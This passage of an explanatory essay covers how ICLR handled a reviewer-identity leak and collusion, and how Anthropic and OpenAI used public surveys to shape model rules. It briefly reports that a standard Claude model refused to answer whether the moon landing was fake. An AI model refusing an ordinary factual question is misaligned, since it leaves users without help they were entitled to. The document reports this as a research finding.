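OpenReview fixed the bug within about an hour of the first report, but people may have been using it since 11 November. The organisers could no longer tell which score changes were honest. Within two days they froze the discussion, restored every review and score to its pre-discussion state, and gave every paper a new area chair whose name had not leaked. They decided against starting again with new reviewers, which would have been simpler, because it would create an unreasonable amount of work.

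The new chairs read the original reviews and the discussion so far. ICLR later said they had to infer the outcome that a normal discussion would have produced. For difficult cases, the organisers put the chairs in groups of three to consult each other. ICLR also banned community members who had tried to collude or had threatened people, and rejected their papers.

Resetting the scores removed any influence from bribes or threats, but it also erased honest changes of mind, which are common in an ordinary year. Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers at ICLR 2025 raised 30% of their scores after the first round and lowered 1.5%, counting only papers that reached a decision.

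The erased changes may have contained less information than their number suggests. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated typical score changes for 2025 without giving reviewers any new information. The reviewers agreed more, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real replies from authors can correct a reviewer's mistake, an effect the simulation left out. The new chairs could still read those replies, so some of the information survived the reset.

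ICLR accepted 5,355 papers and found that acceptance tracked reviewers' opinions about as it had in previous years, which it took as a sign that the approach had worked. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole but is little evidence about individual papers. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment shows that two committees can accept similar numbers of papers and still disagree on half of them.

The timing of the leak made a large difference. *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) explains that the same bug did very little harm to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), another reviewing system, because reviewers had already finalised nearly all their reviews.

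### Fewer people to corrupt

Giving chairs more power weakens attacks that work through scores. A chair can disregard a torpedo review that makes no real argument, or notice that an enthusiastic review ignores an obvious flaw. But the added power also makes each chair a more valuable target for a friend, a rival or someone offering a bribe.

Suppose 1% of people at every level would cheat on a given paper, and they act independently. If the majority of three reviewers decided, cheaters would control the result for about 0.03% of papers. They would control 1% if one area chair decided alone, and 0.01% if an area chair and a senior area chair had to agree. Concentrating power therefore makes manipulation easier when one person can decide alone, but not necessarily when a second person has to agree.

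NeurIPS applied something like the two-person rule in 2025. When reviewers disagreed with each other or the area chair, the program chairs often looked for agreement between the area chair and the senior area chair. ICLR's groups of three offered advice but had no veto. One drawback of a second opinion is that a chair who alone understands an unusual paper may fail to convince a senior colleague.

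The calculation assumes that cheats don't choose their papers, but area chairs bid on papers, as reviewers do. NeurIPS's *AC Guidelines* set aside several days for bidding before the assignment. A dishonest area chair who gets a friend's paper has more influence over it than any of its reviewers, so limiting the probability of getting a particular paper would be at least as useful for area chairs as for reviewers.

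Large conferences also can't assume that their editors are a small, well-known group. In 2025, NeurIPS had to recruit more area chairs who had nominated themselves, and more were new to the job. The program chairs manually checked many of the decisions that didn't fit the reviewers' scores, but didn't have time to check them all.

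## Public surveys on how AI models should behave

An AI company that surveys the public about how its models should behave doesn't have to use the answers, whereas conference chairs can overrule reviewers but still have to choose between papers that reviewers have scored. Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 each asked about a thousand invited people for advice, and staff decided what to do with it.

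### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Constitutional AI is a training method in which an AI model, rather than human raters, compares answers using a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic compiled the constitution for its Claude models from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public involvement in technology, trained a model on principles from the public instead.

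A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. The organisers screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter also excluded people who don't follow news about AI but may still be affected by it.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes a survey that asked participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on short statements and can add their own. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The organisers wrote 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127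 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

### Agreement in both groups

The software grouped participants who had voted similarly. It found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Huang, Liao and colleagues then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus, a form of bridging:

group-aware consensus = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees).

With more groups, the formula would multiply all their shares together. The next table shows three invented statements, assuming the larger group has 65% of participants. A statement needed a score of at least 0.723 to enter the constitution.

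| Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants who agree | Group-aware consensus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% | 90% | 0.72 | Left out |
| 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 | Left out |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Included |

The third statement has the least support overall but is the only one to qualify. The first shows that if 28% of the smaller group, about a tenth of all participants, disagreed or passed, they could keep out a statement that everyone else supported.

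The cut-off of 0.723 resulted from matching the length of Anthropic's constitution. The organisers counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 as well, because they thought training was more likely to work if the two constitutions were similar. The median statement scored 0.70, so many were probably close to the cut-off, and chance would have determined whether some of them were included. The 275 statements that passed moderation received an average of at most 139 votes each, about 50 from the smaller group. If 85% of each group really agreed with a statement, its estimated score could easily be 0.1 too high or too low.

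*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The formula partly addresses this objection, since the larger group can't impose a principle on the smaller one. But it protects only the groups that the software finds. If wheelchair users made up 2% of each group and all of them opposed a statement, the statement could still score 0.96.

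### What the staff removed and merged

Only about a quarter of the participants' statements passed moderation. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything too badly phrased to understand, though they rewrote statements where they could. They also removed requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as one participant's request that the AI report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. This was a reasonable technical decision, but it meant that nobody voted on an idea some of the public may have cared about.

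Three people then independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by consensus. Finally, the team reworded each statement as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Merging defends against brigading because fifty people who submit the same idea get one principle, just as one person would. But it also discards how many people thought of the idea independently. Huang, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they gave every statement equal weight, although some probably mattered more to people than others. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, so participants had no say in whether, for example, honesty should come before kindness.

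### The public model and the standard one

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

Huang, Liao and colleagues trained two models, one public and one standard, that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

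The public model's answers to political survey questions resembled Americans' opinions slightly less than the standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. This is probably because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to take a side. Following the public's rules for a chatbot therefore doesn't necessarily bring a model's answers closer to the public's opinions.

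The experiment didn't directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow any specific principle. The public's influence on the constitution's text is therefore much better established than its influence on the model's behaviour.

### OpenAI's survey of 2025

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people living in 19 countries to judge answers rather than write rules. It wanted to compare their judgments with its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Roughly a third of the participants lived in the United States. All had to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

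OpenAI selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Each came with four answers, one from GPT-4o and three written to represent different opinions on how to respond. Participants ranked the answers, explained their ranking, and rated and wrote criteria for a good answer. Each person did this for 5 to 20 prompts.

The company then had an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

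The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds if it counts pairs of answers, because random guessing would then score 50%. It may also overstate how well the Spec matches public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Where the Spec was vague, the model could have agreed with participants simply because its training had taught it what people like.

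OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the first, an AI looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that made the ranking model agree more with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher recognised that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but a researcher couldn't read explanations from a million people.

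OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have endorsed them. It also looked for preferences the crowd shared and left disagreements for later research. Unlike the Anthropic experiment, the survey therefore had no formal rule to stop a large group from outvoting a small one.

### Adopted, postponed and refused

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, planned product changes and practical constraints. It distinguished changes of principle from clarifications, where the public's wishes already fitted the Spec's principles but the wording was unclear. It was less willing to change rules that rank high in the Spec's hierarchy, particularly those that users and developers can't override.

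LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted a change to its guidance on political content, postponed a proposal to allow erotica for adults, and refused one to allow political content tailored to a particular audience.

The refusal shows why a company might have good reason to overrule a survey. A participant who sees one persuasive message may find it harmless, and may be right. But OpenAI warns that allowing such messages could let someone produce them on a mass scale, which a person ranking four answers has no reason to consider. Similarly, participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the risk of users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Asking more people the same question would not have supplied this information, though telling participants about the risks and giving them time to discuss them might have.

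### Invited samples compared with open votes

Suppose 10,000 people in a country of 200 million adults agree to demand that chatbots support their cause. If a company holds an open vote and 1,000 other people take part, the campaigners outnumber them ten to one. If it invites 1,000 adults at random, the chance of inviting even one campaigner is only about 5%, and the campaigners can't raise it by opening more accounts.

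However, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's sample was drawn at random from the whole public. Anthropic recruited participants through a survey company, so protection against fake accounts depended partly on how well that company checked its members. If the company had 200,000 accounts and one person controlled 2,000 of them, about 10 of every 1,000 participants would be fake. This would still do far less damage than an open vote in which all 2,000 could take part.

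The first drawback of an invited sample is its smaller size. A sample of a thousand people can estimate a whole country's opinion to within about 3 percentage points. But it would include only about ten members of a minority that makes up 1% of the population, and the margin of error for their opinion would be about 31 points. OpenAI's participants outside the United States averaged about 37 per country, so even the national results would have a margin of error of about 16 points.

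Participants also have less control over the subject. OpenAI chose every prompt, so participants could raise a problem the company hadn't thought of only in comments on something else. Anthropic's participants could propose their own statements, but only about the chatbot's behaviour. Huang, Liao and colleagues point out that their process didn't cover how the company should operate.

An invited sample also reveals little about how strongly people feel. An "Agree" from a person whose safety depends on a rule counts the same as one from a person who has never thought about it. In an open vote, people show they care by turning up. The users who wanted GPT-4o back spoke up within a day, whereas a survey of 1,000 people might have included few who were attached to it. But brigades turn up too, so a company that treats participation as evidence of strong feeling has to work out which participants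 are sincere.

### Advice that a company can refuse

In the earlier chatbot example, the crowd had 20% of the weight, so honest users could count on moving the expert's score at least a little. A survey panel has no such guarantee, and one can object that advice a company may refuse at will isn't influence at all. The company can accept the proposals it already liked and present them as the public's choice. It can also avoid asking questions whose answers it expects to reject. Even real agreement may change little, because a clarification, as OpenAI defines it, doesn't change the underlying principle.

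The reply is that a company faces consequences for refusing advice if it publishes the advice, its decisions and its reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI both released their survey data, so outsiders can compare what participants wanted with what the company did. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit".

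There is some evidence that people read the record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with the previous one, which he could do because both were public. He criticised OpenAI for removing sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious, and for moving the rule about controlling side effects to a level where users can override it. But a critical blog post does little harm to a large company, and even less if few people read the changes.

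Changes are also hard to trace back to the public. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said it would publish new versions online but not write a post about every update. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list what changed on 18 August 2026, including new guidance on false premises and on relationships with teenagers, but not who asked for the changes. OpenAI said in March 2026 that many changes since the first version had come from public feedback. Without a list matching changes to feedback, outsiders can't tell how many of those changes OpenAI would have made anyway.

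Public surveys have contributed to more than one version of OpenAI's Model Spec. By February 2025, OpenAI had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and the results informed some of that month's changes. In March 2026, the company said it was still investing in collective alignment. Anyone at OpenAI could propose a change, and staff from several departments approved the final text.

It isn't clear that the October 2026 revision drew on another survey. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the revision, which reorganised the Spec around five values, such as faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Neither Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) nor Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a survey. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI said it would keep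 improving the Spec as it learned from research, real-world use and feedback.

Constantin reports that OpenAI also asked the public where they disagreed with the new balance. Anyone can answer such a request, including an organised group. If OpenAI's staff judged the arguments without counting replies, the group would gain little by sending thousands of identical ones, but thousands of people who independently had the same complaint would also gain little from their numbers.
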